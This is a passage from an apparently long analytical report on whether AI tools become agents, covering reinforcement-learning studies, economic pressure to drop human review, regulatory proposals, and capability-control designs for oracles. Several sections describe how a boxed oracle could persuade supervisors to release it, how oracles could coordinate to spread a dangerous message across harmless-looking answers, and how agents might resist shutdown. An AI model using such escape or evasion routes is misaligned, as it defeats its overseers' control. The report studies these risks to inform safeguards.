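*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes from experiments like these that the original models already had all the reasoning paths of the trained ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports significant gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, which can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after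 training. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, although a single attempt succeeded only 23.5 per cent of the time.

The most detailed measurement comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, on which reinforcement learning raised a small open model's success rate from 10 to 19.3 per cent. They then ran the original and trained models side by side. The original model wrote the solution, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed.

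The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but success rose to 18.4 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the whole gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one does, produced 35 per cent of the gain. The later substitutions mattered more, and most of their further benefit disappeared when the researchers inserted the original model's own first choice at the points of disagreement.

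These results support Barak, but Zhang and colleagues note that each borrowed token changes everything the original model writes after it. Solutions became nearly twice as long, and a few decisions about when to keep checking can redirect a whole argument. The combined system also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model, so the training had narrowed the range of solutions the model tried.

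Other experiments found abilities that seem new. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. If the model had even a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt before this training, it should have succeeded about 13 times across 100 test puzzles.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but did not extend what they could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only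 occasionally, did extend it, by up to 42 per cent. Reinforcement learning could not teach the models a type of story problem that was absent from their earlier training data, but it worked well if 1 per cent of that data had been of that type.

The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the debate unresolved but says the effect depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the original model can do. That seems the best reading for now. The experiments used small models, whereas frontier developers train for much longer on a much wider range of tasks.

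Reliability alone may also matter more than "sharpening existing abilities" suggests. A model that gets each step of a task right 90 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps without an error about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 61 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning could thus make long tasks possible without teaching a model any new steps, which fits both Barak's account of where the knowledge comes from and Soares's account of what long tasks need. None of these studies measured whether the models came to care about anything outside the answer. Training rewarded correct text, and a model can get better at producing it without having any preference about the world.

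### Specialised and general systems

Generality and agency have often increased together in actual systems, so the evidence on whether high capability requires agency is easy to misread. The best systems for predicting protein structure and playing chess are still specialised. Both tasks have an exact measure of success and abundant data, from measured structures for proteins and from games that programs play against themselves for chess. A chess engine selects moves in order to win, while AlphaFold predicts structures without pursuing a goal, so narrow systems can be superhuman with or without agency.

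In mathematics, by contrast, general models overtook specialised provers in 2026. The Lean project's timeline lists two specialised provers among the milestones of late 2025. *Nature* published the Google DeepMind system that had reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the company Harmonic released Aristotle. Williams dates the change to May 2026, when an OpenAI language model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. A collective of OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and in October the company released 706 significant results at once.

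On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also found no errors.

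A general model has an advantage on a problem like this. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A prover trained only on formal competition problems is poorly equipped to find either. The DeepMind prover had also learned through reinforcement learning, by trying out proofs and keeping those that Lean accepted, so general models overtook it mainly because of their breadth, which came from predicting an enormous variety of text.

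The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about agency. Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude for about six weeks, and by his account Claude was well ahead of him towards the end. To produce millions of lines that a checker will accept, a system has to keep returning to a target after thousands of failures, much as Soares described. But a person supplied that target, and nobody has reported how well the same model would have done if a person had carried out every step between its answers. That comparison would show how much of the result came from agency and how much from breadth.

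Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and Williams takes that possibility seriously. He also considers the opposite possibility, that the ability needed to solve it may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. In Bostrom's scenario, an agent consumes the solar system to find its proof, whereas Claude needed no such resources. This shows only that the problem was easier than the scenario assumed. It doesn't show how a system would behave if it had to acquire far more resources to succeed.

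### How pretrained models changed Drexler's picture

Drexler forecast a large pool of separate AI services, and many readers took him to mean that developers would train a new system for each task. Language models made that wasteful, because one general model can be adapted to many tasks. If training a system from scratch costs $10 million per task, 100 tasks cost $1 billion. If a general model costs $300 million and adapting it costs $1 million per task, the same 100 tasks cost $400 million, and the next one costs $1 million instead of $10 million.

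Drexler has accepted much of this. He had argued that combining many abilities in one system would be very complex, but now says that language models weaken that argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thinks they support his distinction between learning and competence, because they learn a great deal without pursuing goals. He points out that general models still do specialised jobs. A company can adapt one copy to translate contracts and another to answer medical questions, and smaller specialised versions are cheaper to run.

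A narrow job description may now provide less safety than it once did. Drexler relied on optimisation to strip out abilities a task didn't need. But a general model adapted to translate contracts may keep most of what it learned about programming and persuasion, and a different prompt may be enough to bring those abilities back. Services adapted from the same base model can also share its flaws, which reduces the variety Drexler wanted among systems that check one another. He now says general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.

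## Whether competition turns tools into agents

Even if a tool can be as intelligent as an agent, companies may stop building tools because agents make more money. Branwen makes this economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, separately from the claim that agency raises intelligence. It has four premises:

1. Users want results, and advice is only a substitute. People who ask Google Maps for a route would rather arrive without having to drive.
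2. Human approval is slow compared with a machine's work.
3. A company that stops asking for approval will therefore beat rivals that keep asking.
4. Nobody prevents companies from doing this.

If all four premises are true, systems that start out as tools will end up acting on their own, whatever their designers intended. But the premises could be true of some industries and not others, so the argument might apply to share trading but not to surgery.

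### Why review costs more as machines get faster

Suppose an engineering firm needs 9 hours to prepare a design and 1 hour for a senior engineer to review it. The firm then buys an AI system that prepares designs 100 times faster, in about 5 minutes. A job now takes 1.09 hours instead of 10, so the firm is about 9 times faster, but it would be about 111 times faster if it skipped the review.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the steps that stay slow take up more and more of the total time. If the system works k times faster than people, the firm's overall gain is:

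- With review: 10 / (9/k + 1)
- Without review: 10 / (9/k)

| Speed of the system (k) | Gain with review | Gain without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 111 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,111 times |

If the firm keeps the review, it can never become 10 times faster, however good the system gets. When the system is 10 times faster than people, dropping the review roughly doubles the firm's speed. When the system is 1,000 times faster, the review still takes an hour, but dropping it makes the firm 112 times faster.

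Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of the decision.

A reviewer can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. According to Branwen, from around 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. But chess suits the argument unusually well, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a lost game harms nobody.

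Elsewhere, mistakes cost money, and a company that drops its reviews may lose more than it gains. Suppose a review costs $100 and prevents a serious error in one design out of 50. The review pays for itself if an error costs the firm more than $5,000. If each error costs the firm $20,000, the review saves it $400 on average, and a rival that skips reviews will be worse off. But if customers and bystanders bear most of that $20,000 and the firm pays only $2,000, the review saves the firm just $40. The firm then drops the review, although it would still prevent an average of $400 in total damage. Competition therefore removes oversight most readily where other people pay for the mistakes.

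Branwen mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software cost it more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. A high-frequency trading firm can't keep many people in the loop, so they may not understand a problem in time to stop it. The market punished Knight, which needed a rescue from outside investors, but high-frequency trading continued because slower firms would still have lost money.

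### When the best plan is to let the planner act

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend becoming an agent. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the best way to achieve a goal with their resources, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. Armstrong therefore argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might be less explicit, such as copying the tool's software into an agent, or having people consult the tool constantly and always take its advice.

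The engineering firm example shows how this could happen without any scheming. If the firm asks its system how to produce 1,000 designs in the fewest hours, and the system considers plans with and without reviews, it will rank the plan without reviews first because that plan takes 90 hours instead of 1,090.

Armstrong goes further and describes the tool as "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent. This doesn't follow, because Karnofsky's tool ranks and displays plans, and ranking a plan first is different from trying to get someone to adopt it. The firm's managers can read the plan and reject it.

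A commenter on the essay objected that a tool given a finite task and told to stop afterwards would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be one that creates an agent. The commenter answered that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is true, but Google Maps searches only for routes, so its results can never include a change to its own permissions. Drexler's proposed design systems have a similar limit, since no component has the task of improving its own structure. Developers can rule out Armstrong's plan in this way for a narrow tool. It is harder for a general planner that a company uses to reorganise its staff and software, because the company wants the planner to consider changes to its own role.

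Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Tools seem more likely to become agents this way. A company might build an agent without ever deciding to, by letting its tool send routine reminders, then pay invoices under $100, then pay larger ones from known suppliers.

### Drexler's answers

Drexler agrees that users want results but draws the opposite conclusion. In chapter 12 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that people value AI systems for what they do, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. A company that wants its goods delivered can buy a driving service, and it gains nothing more if the service can also rewrite its own code and pursue goals in the wider world.

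Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Branwen means any system that acts without approval, which includes a self-driving car. Drexler says general agents that modify themselves offer "no compelling value", but he counts agents with stable, bounded tasks among his services. Both could be right, because competition might fill the economy with systems that act without approval on limited tasks and still give nobody a reason to build one system with an integrated goal structure. That world would be very different from the one Karnofsky hoped for, in which a person approves each action.

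Drexler also sees practical advantages in keeping services separate, because developers can test each component on its own and compare competing versions. A component that predicts human preferences, for example, is easier to test alone than inside an agent that might have a reason to deceive its testers. But although he claims that agents add little value, he still thinks it likely that "AGI will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented", because advanced services would make general agents easier to build and many people have long wanted to build one. His optimism therefore depends partly on somebody stopping or controlling such agents.

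Drexler responds to the problem of slow approval in chapter 24 by arguing that people can guide and monitor research from outside the fast loop. The engineering firm could do something similar by reviewing one design in 20, chosen at random. The average design would then take 0.14 hours, making the firm about 71 times faster than before it bought the system. The firm would learn much about how often the system makes mistakes, but it would release the other 19 designs unreviewed, which may be acceptable for garden sheds but not for bridges.

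Drexler limits the argument of chapter 24 to basic AI research, such as work on better training methods, because the products of that research need not affect the world until someone applies them. He says applications raise other concerns and will often need extensive human involvement. Chapter 26 gives a different answer for applications, arguing that oversight is part of the work. When a couple choose between plans for a kitchen, they are telling the designer what they want, and a firm that skips this step will finish sooner but deliver the wrong kitchen. This argument is convincing where the customer's wishes are the main uncertainty. It is less convincing where reviewers check for technical errors, because a better system makes fewer errors and the review becomes harder to justify.

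In Chapter 27, Drexler concedes that competition favours AI control of tactical actions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, where a slow response can mean losing. He argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options," he writes, and people can choose among those options without falling behind. People can also approve a strategy in advance that allows very fast responses. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy includes launching a counterstrike at short notice. Since handing over strategic decisions would bring growing risks for little benefit, Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

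Leaders will probably want to keep the final say, but it may give them little control. Drexler suggests that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". If an AI system drew up the menu and the leader cannot judge it, the system has already made most of the decision. Branwen cites signs that operational pressure was turning the human supervisors of American military drones into rubber stamps, even while the Pentagon insisted that a person would always decide. Much therefore depends on how well human reviewers catch errors.

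Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy. Suppose a retailer lets a system set the prices of 50,000 products every few minutes. The system may turn the company into a discount chain before the board meets to discuss whether it should be one.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues take a position closer to Branwen's. They accept that a system may not need agency to reach superhuman performance, but they call the pressure to reduce human oversight "a significant driver toward autonomy" and expect the systems with the greatest impact to be "fully autonomous agents". Human feedback is slow and expensive, both during training and afterwards. An agent that receives fewer corrections relies more on its internal objectives, which makes it more likely to seek resources or resist shutdown in ways nobody intended. They support their forecast with reasoning, not economic data, but they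 work at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems.

### How much AI systems do unaided

Developers are trying to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects examples from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its developer conference around the "age of AI agents", and Google announced an agent that could watch a person do a task once and then plan similar tasks. These announcements are good evidence that companies think customers want agents, but they show much less about what the agents can do.

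METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

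The engineering firm's 10-hour job would be well within that range if it were a software task. But a horizon based on a 50% success rate is a poor guide to when a company can drop its reviews. A firm would not outcompete its rivals if half the designs it sent out were wrong. To remove the reviewer, it needs a system that almost never fails, or a job where failures do little harm and are easy to undo.

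OpenAI's agents are still much more reliable at some parts of its research than at others. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October they completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A manager could reasonably stop checking every report on a training run long before letting the agents change the serving code on their own.

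At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt reported the figure in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), along with the company's finding that its AI progress had not sped up significantly.

Amdahl's law may help to explain why. If the engineering firm reviewed 88 per cent of its designs instead of all of them, its gain would rise only from 9.2 to 10.3 times. If it reviewed half, the gain would be 17 times. Most of the benefit comes only when hardly any jobs need a person. Steering a code change is not the same as an hour of review, so the numbers don't transfer exactly. But a similar pattern would mean that the pressure to remove people could look weak for years and then increase quickly once systems become reliable.

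All these figures come from software and AI research, where automatic tests catch many mistakes. They measure what agents can do or how developers use them, but not why developers use them that way. The economic argument predicts that companies will drop human approval because their rivals have, but nobody has yet counted how many have done so for that reason.

### Who might stop it

The premise that nobody stops companies is already false in some places. For example, the law requires people to approve clinical trials. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the competitive pressure would remain. It is harder to say whether restraint could extend to the most capable general systems.

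A company might choose to hold back. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced a programme to build systems that far exceed people in particular fields, with medical diagnosis as a leading example. He rejected the goal of an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy and said the company wanted AI that stays within limits and serves people. In this report's terms, these systems would be closer to a set of narrow superintelligences than to a general one.

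Microsoft's programme shows that a large company sees a market for specialised systems, but not that a company could stay competitive without agents, which Microsoft also promotes and sells. A system limited to medicine can still be an agent, for example if it orders tests and adjusts doses by itself. And a company that voluntarily limits itself to tools can reverse that choice under the competitive pressure that the argument describes.

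### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre wants governments to change the competition itself. In *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes to keep developers from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, through four measures:

- **Accounting:** Developers measure and report the computing power they use to train and run their models, and regulators verify the figures.
- **Caps:** The law sets hard limits on computing power. A limit on training keeps systems from becoming too capable, and a limit on operation keeps them from running too fast. Security features in the chips help to enforce both.
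- **Liability:** Developers of systems that combine all three properties are strictly liable for harm, meaning that they pay even if nobody proves negligence. Developers of more limited systems get legal protection from this liability.
- **Tiered rules:** The most dangerous systems need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone develops or releases them. Weaker and more specialised systems face lighter rules.

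Two of these measures reduce the incentive to drop human review. The first is a limit on operating speed. If the engineering firm's system were held to 10 times human speed, the firm without review would be about twice as fast as its careful rival, compared with 12 times as fast at 100 times human speed. The second is strict liability, which makes the company pay the full $20,000 for each error, so the $100 review is worth keeping. The legal protection for limited systems also gives companies a commercial reason to build tools.

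Liability works less well for the disasters that worry Aguirre most. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so liability beyond what it can pay no longer affects its decisions. That is a reason to combine liability with caps and advance approval, as he does.

The caps also have weaknesses. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether a system is an agent. A large protein predictor may use a lot of it, whereas the scaffold that turns a chatbot into an agent uses very little. Caps also become looser as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow about 240 times as much effective compute after five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of companies that had just found a cheaper way to do useful work.

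### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic proposal in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

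The Act would permanently ban such systems and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules for it. Cappelletti (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval before release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

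The bill also targets precursor traits, which are abilities that its sponsors consider dangerous in themselves. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the Act would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The summary also lists unauthorised cyberattacks and says the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities.

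Unlike Aguirre's proposal, the Act's main definition does not mention autonomy or goals. A question-answering system that matched people across a broad range of subjects would be illegal even if it could only answer questions. The Act would therefore ban general tools as well as agents, which would stop competition from turning one into the other. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold would fall outside the definition, but developers could not make a general system legal by making it less autonomous. The definition also covers much weaker systems than Bostrom's does, because a system would only have to match people in a broad range of domains, not surpass them in virtually all.

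Without the phrase about easy modification, a developer could sell a model just below the limit and leave customers to add the scaffold that pushes it over. But the phrase also makes a model's legality depend on what other people could build around it, which the developer may not know at release.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Supporters could answer that this is why they want a pause now. The objection is still a strong criticism of the bill's drafting, because a criminal law with 20-year sentences has to make clear in advance what people may not build, and researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a system matches people across many domains.

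### Enforcement and rival countries

Aguirre argues that governments could enforce limits through the supply of hardware, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that AI needs. Regulators could check these companies more easily than they could check thousands of software firms. He compares the security features he wants in the chips with those already in phones. Such controls would be more effective against large training runs than against people who add scaffolds to models they already have.

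A law that binds every company in a country prevents domestic rivals from gaining an advantage over careful companies by dropping their reviews. This may be one reason some developers want rules. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Act, and that President Trump's resistance to more oversight had put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. However, support for some federal rules does not imply support for this ban.

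The penalty remains between countries. Genewein and colleagues warn that development could move to places with weaker rules, and they call harmonised international standards an "elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target". They also describe a selection effect in which states that adopt technologies that increase their power tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse lose influence. This is the economic argument applied to governments instead of companies.

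Sanders and Casar propose making international agreements US policy and using export controls against countries that stay outside them. In the same month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Aguirre compares the agreements he wants with those on nuclear weapons, which rival states accepted out of self-interest. Model weights are much easier to copy and hide than a uranium plant, which weakens the comparison. It also holds only if governments come to see an uncontrolled agent as a danger to the country that builds it. Aguirre believes it would be, since he expects such a system to take power from its owners instead of giving it to them. A government that expects to keep control of its system has much less reason to sign an agreement.

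## Isolation and outside oversight of systems without goals

A tool or an oracle needs safeguards, and most of those proposed are forms of capability control, which means limiting what a system can do, regardless of its goals. Developers can isolate the system, limit the information it has, restrict the form of its answers, or have someone check the answers before anyone acts on them.

If a system has no goals, isolation and outside oversight guard against mistakes and misuse. They also provide some protection if its developers are wrong and it does have goals, which testing alone may not be able to rule out in a powerful model.

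### Keeping the system apart

Sequestration means isolating a system from networks, equipment and people except through a controlled channel. A strictly sequestered oracle might run on a computer with its own power supply, no network connection and one text terminal, where a few trained operators type questions and read the replies.

The classic analysis, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), examines ways to control an oracle, a system that acts only by answering questions, and finds that even this presents considerable challenges. Engineers can cut cables and shield a room, but the oracle is useless unless its answers get out. If an operator builds a machine from the oracle's blueprint, the oracle has affected the world about as much as it could have through a network cable.

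*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal games in which one person played an oracle and tried to persuade a supervisor to let it out. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often. These games are weak evidence about how trained staff would behave, but a superintelligent oracle could be more persuasive than the people who played it.

Sequestration depends on the barrier having no gaps and on the system's output never leading the people who read it to do serious harm. It also makes a system less useful. An isolated medical adviser can't look up last week's clinical trial results unless somebody brings them in, and a company can't strictly sequester a chatbot while selling access to millions of strangers.

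### Limiting what it knows

A system will find it hard to plan around things it knows nothing about. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, based a safety proposal on this idea four years before his book on AI services. He assumes difficult circumstances, in which AI can already improve AI without any clear limit, nobody can see what the resulting systems know, and people will use them anyway. His procedure separates the ability to learn from the knowledge a system has gained:

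1. Developers have the AI rewrite itself as the smallest program that can still pass a broad set of learning tests. The "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length, the measure of smallness.
2. They make several copies of this nearly empty learner and teach each copy one field, using material that people have audited.
3. They can then shrink each specialist again, this time removing its ability to learn.
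4. They start every task from the same saved version, so that a specialist keeps nothing from one task to the next.

The first step removes facts because facts take up space and are easy to teach again later. Vocabulary is Drexler's main example. Infants learn to speak without being born with a dictionary, and no program could work out English words from general principles. Nor could it work out history, most of biology or physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Detailed plans for the outside world also consist largely of such facts, so a plan that doesn't help with the learning tests should disappear, even if nobody knew it was there.

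Drexler illustrates the result with an engineering system. One component talks to the customer and exchanges sketches but does no engineering. Another turns the conversation into a physical specification. Separate components then generate designs and test them in simulation. The design components need no information about language or politics.

The procedure assumes that people can judge what a specialist might infer from what they taught it. Drexler says this is sometimes clear, but for informal knowledge about the world it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". The procedure also assumes that the original AI is not yet working against its developers, or that they can go back to an earlier, harmless version. Drexler adds that even then, these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system with practically unlimited abilities.

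Developers have since done nearly the opposite of what Drexler proposed, training general models first and specialising them afterwards. A learner that started empty and studied only aerodynamics might be safer than such a model but much less capable. Drexler's proposal avoids this limitation only because it starts with a learner that is already superintelligent.

Filtering training data is a less drastic way to limit knowledge. Developers remove documents on a dangerous subject, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, before training the model. This has an advantage over teaching a finished model to refuse, because no prompt can bring out knowledge that the model never acquired.

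Scale makes filtering difficult. If one in 100,000 of 10 billion documents is dangerous, a filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones still leaves 1,000. If it also wrongly removes 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the model loses about 100 million documents, many of which may contain the ordinary biology that a medical adviser needs. Filtering works only if the remaining dangerous documents are too few to learn from, the model can't deduce what is missing, and the knowledge stays out. But a user can paste the missing text into a prompt, and a scaffold with web search may let the model find it.

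### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed two oracles that should be safe even if the system inside is hostile. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give the answer that gets it released.

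One remedy is to end the oracle's run before anyone reads its answer, so that it can't gain anything from the reader's reaction. But then it gains nothing from being right either. Their counterfactual oracle solves this by sometimes hiding the answer:

- On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the forecast and gives the oracle its reward.
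- On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward can be written as

R = I · S(F, o), for example with S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

I is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, which rewards an honest forecast. The oracle does best by giving the average value of F that it predicts if nobody reads the answer. Predicting a bank run to cause one would not raise its score, because a hidden forecast can't frighten depositors.

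Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those forecasts but not on public ones.

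An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would do best by announcing 10.5 for that company, because the result would then match the forecast (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6 and is wrong by 1.8. Its forecast still affects the company, but the oracle didn't choose it for that effect.

That error is the main way the design loses usefulness, since the oracle describes a world in which nobody has its advice. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them. If an oracle forecasts that a dam will fail if nobody reads the forecast, engineers who do read it can repair the dam. The design is much less helpful to a company that wants to know how investors will react to a published forecast.

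It also limits what people can ask. An automatic system has to be able to score the answer, so the question must be exact and the event must be observed. People can ask whether a medical treatment works only if doctors are willing to test it even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. When the answer does stay hidden, people also can't put the question to a second oracle, because if the first oracle predicted that they would, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

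The oracle also learns slowly. If one answer in 100 stays hidden, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. Hiding answers more often speeds up learning but leaves people with fewer forecasts. The 2021 paper proposes a variant in which answers disappear only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Users would then see every answer, but the forecasts would depend on how well the system models a world where its answers stay hidden.

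The design's safety depends on the automatic scorer. If the oracle could influence the scorer, or if someone read a hidden answer, the oracle could again gain from manipulation.

### Choosing from a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people have judged safe. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either word could persuade someone to release the oracle. For longer answers, developers would estimate how long a message must be to be dangerous and allow only shorter ones.

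People read every answer from this oracle, and they can reward it after seeing what happened. For example, it might choose the share that will do best over the next week. If r is the chosen share's actual rank among n shares, the reward is

R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

If the oracle chooses among ten shares, its reward is 1 for the best, 0.78 for the third best and 0 for the worst. People can also base the reward on their own judgment. To choose a research project, for example, they could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out. A counterfactual oracle can't easily handle such a question, because no automatic system can score the answer.

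A low-bandwidth oracle can still give a self-fulfilling answer. If investors buy whichever share it names, the oracle may do best by naming one that their purchases will push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

The larger loss is in what the oracle can express. It can choose among drugs that chemists have already listed, but it can't describe a new one or explain its choice. Asking more questions would help, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. But those answers together could also convey a message that nobody has judged safe.

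Armstrong and O'Rourke consider two oracles that each give five bits of an answer. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe outputs, but together they can produce 1,024 combinations. The method is safe if people can confirm that the first oracle's half of the answer is correct and reward that oracle before they run the second. If people can check only the complete answer, the oracles could coordinate to produce a dangerous one. For the same reason, an oracle must optimize only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it might spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking replies.

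Both designs are convincing solutions to the problem Armstrong and O'Rourke set, that an oracle might manipulate people into releasing it, but neither guarantees good advice. For example, "yes" is a safe answer by their definition even if the question is whether to demolish a hospital.

### Answers that are cheap or expensive to check

Whether people can rely on checking depends heavily on the kind of question. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 2,021 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 43 × 47 is correct. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much larger example. Because a computer could check the proof, mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude or know whether it had goals, but they still had to make sure the proven theorem was the one they wanted.

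Suppose an oracle recommends a new pension system. The effects will take 40 years to appear, nobody can see what would have happened without it, and experts may disagree about what counts as success. Reviewers can check for arithmetic errors and obvious omissions, but beyond that they mostly have to decide whether the plan seems reasonable, so a persuasive bad plan could pass.

Many useful answers fall between these extremes because people can check some of their properties but not others. Engineers can simulate a bridge under heavy traffic and high winds to check its strength, but the simulation will not reveal a form of decay they forgot to include. Tests can show that a program produces the right results, but not that it does nothing else.

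One response is to use a powerful system only where its answers are easy to check. This would still allow a lot of mathematics and software, and parts of engineering. But it would exclude most questions about politics, business strategy and how to live, which may be where people most want advice. Another response is to have separate AI systems look for faults, though they add little protection if they share the same flaws.

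### How good advice weakens review

Human review depends on reviewers having the time and knowledge to find errors, and disagreeing when they should. Companies may drop reviewers partly because of the cost of their time. A reviewer who sees mostly good answers also gets used to agreeing. If a system makes a mistake in one answer out of 500 and a doctor reads 20 answers a day, the doctor will see about one mistake every 25 working days.

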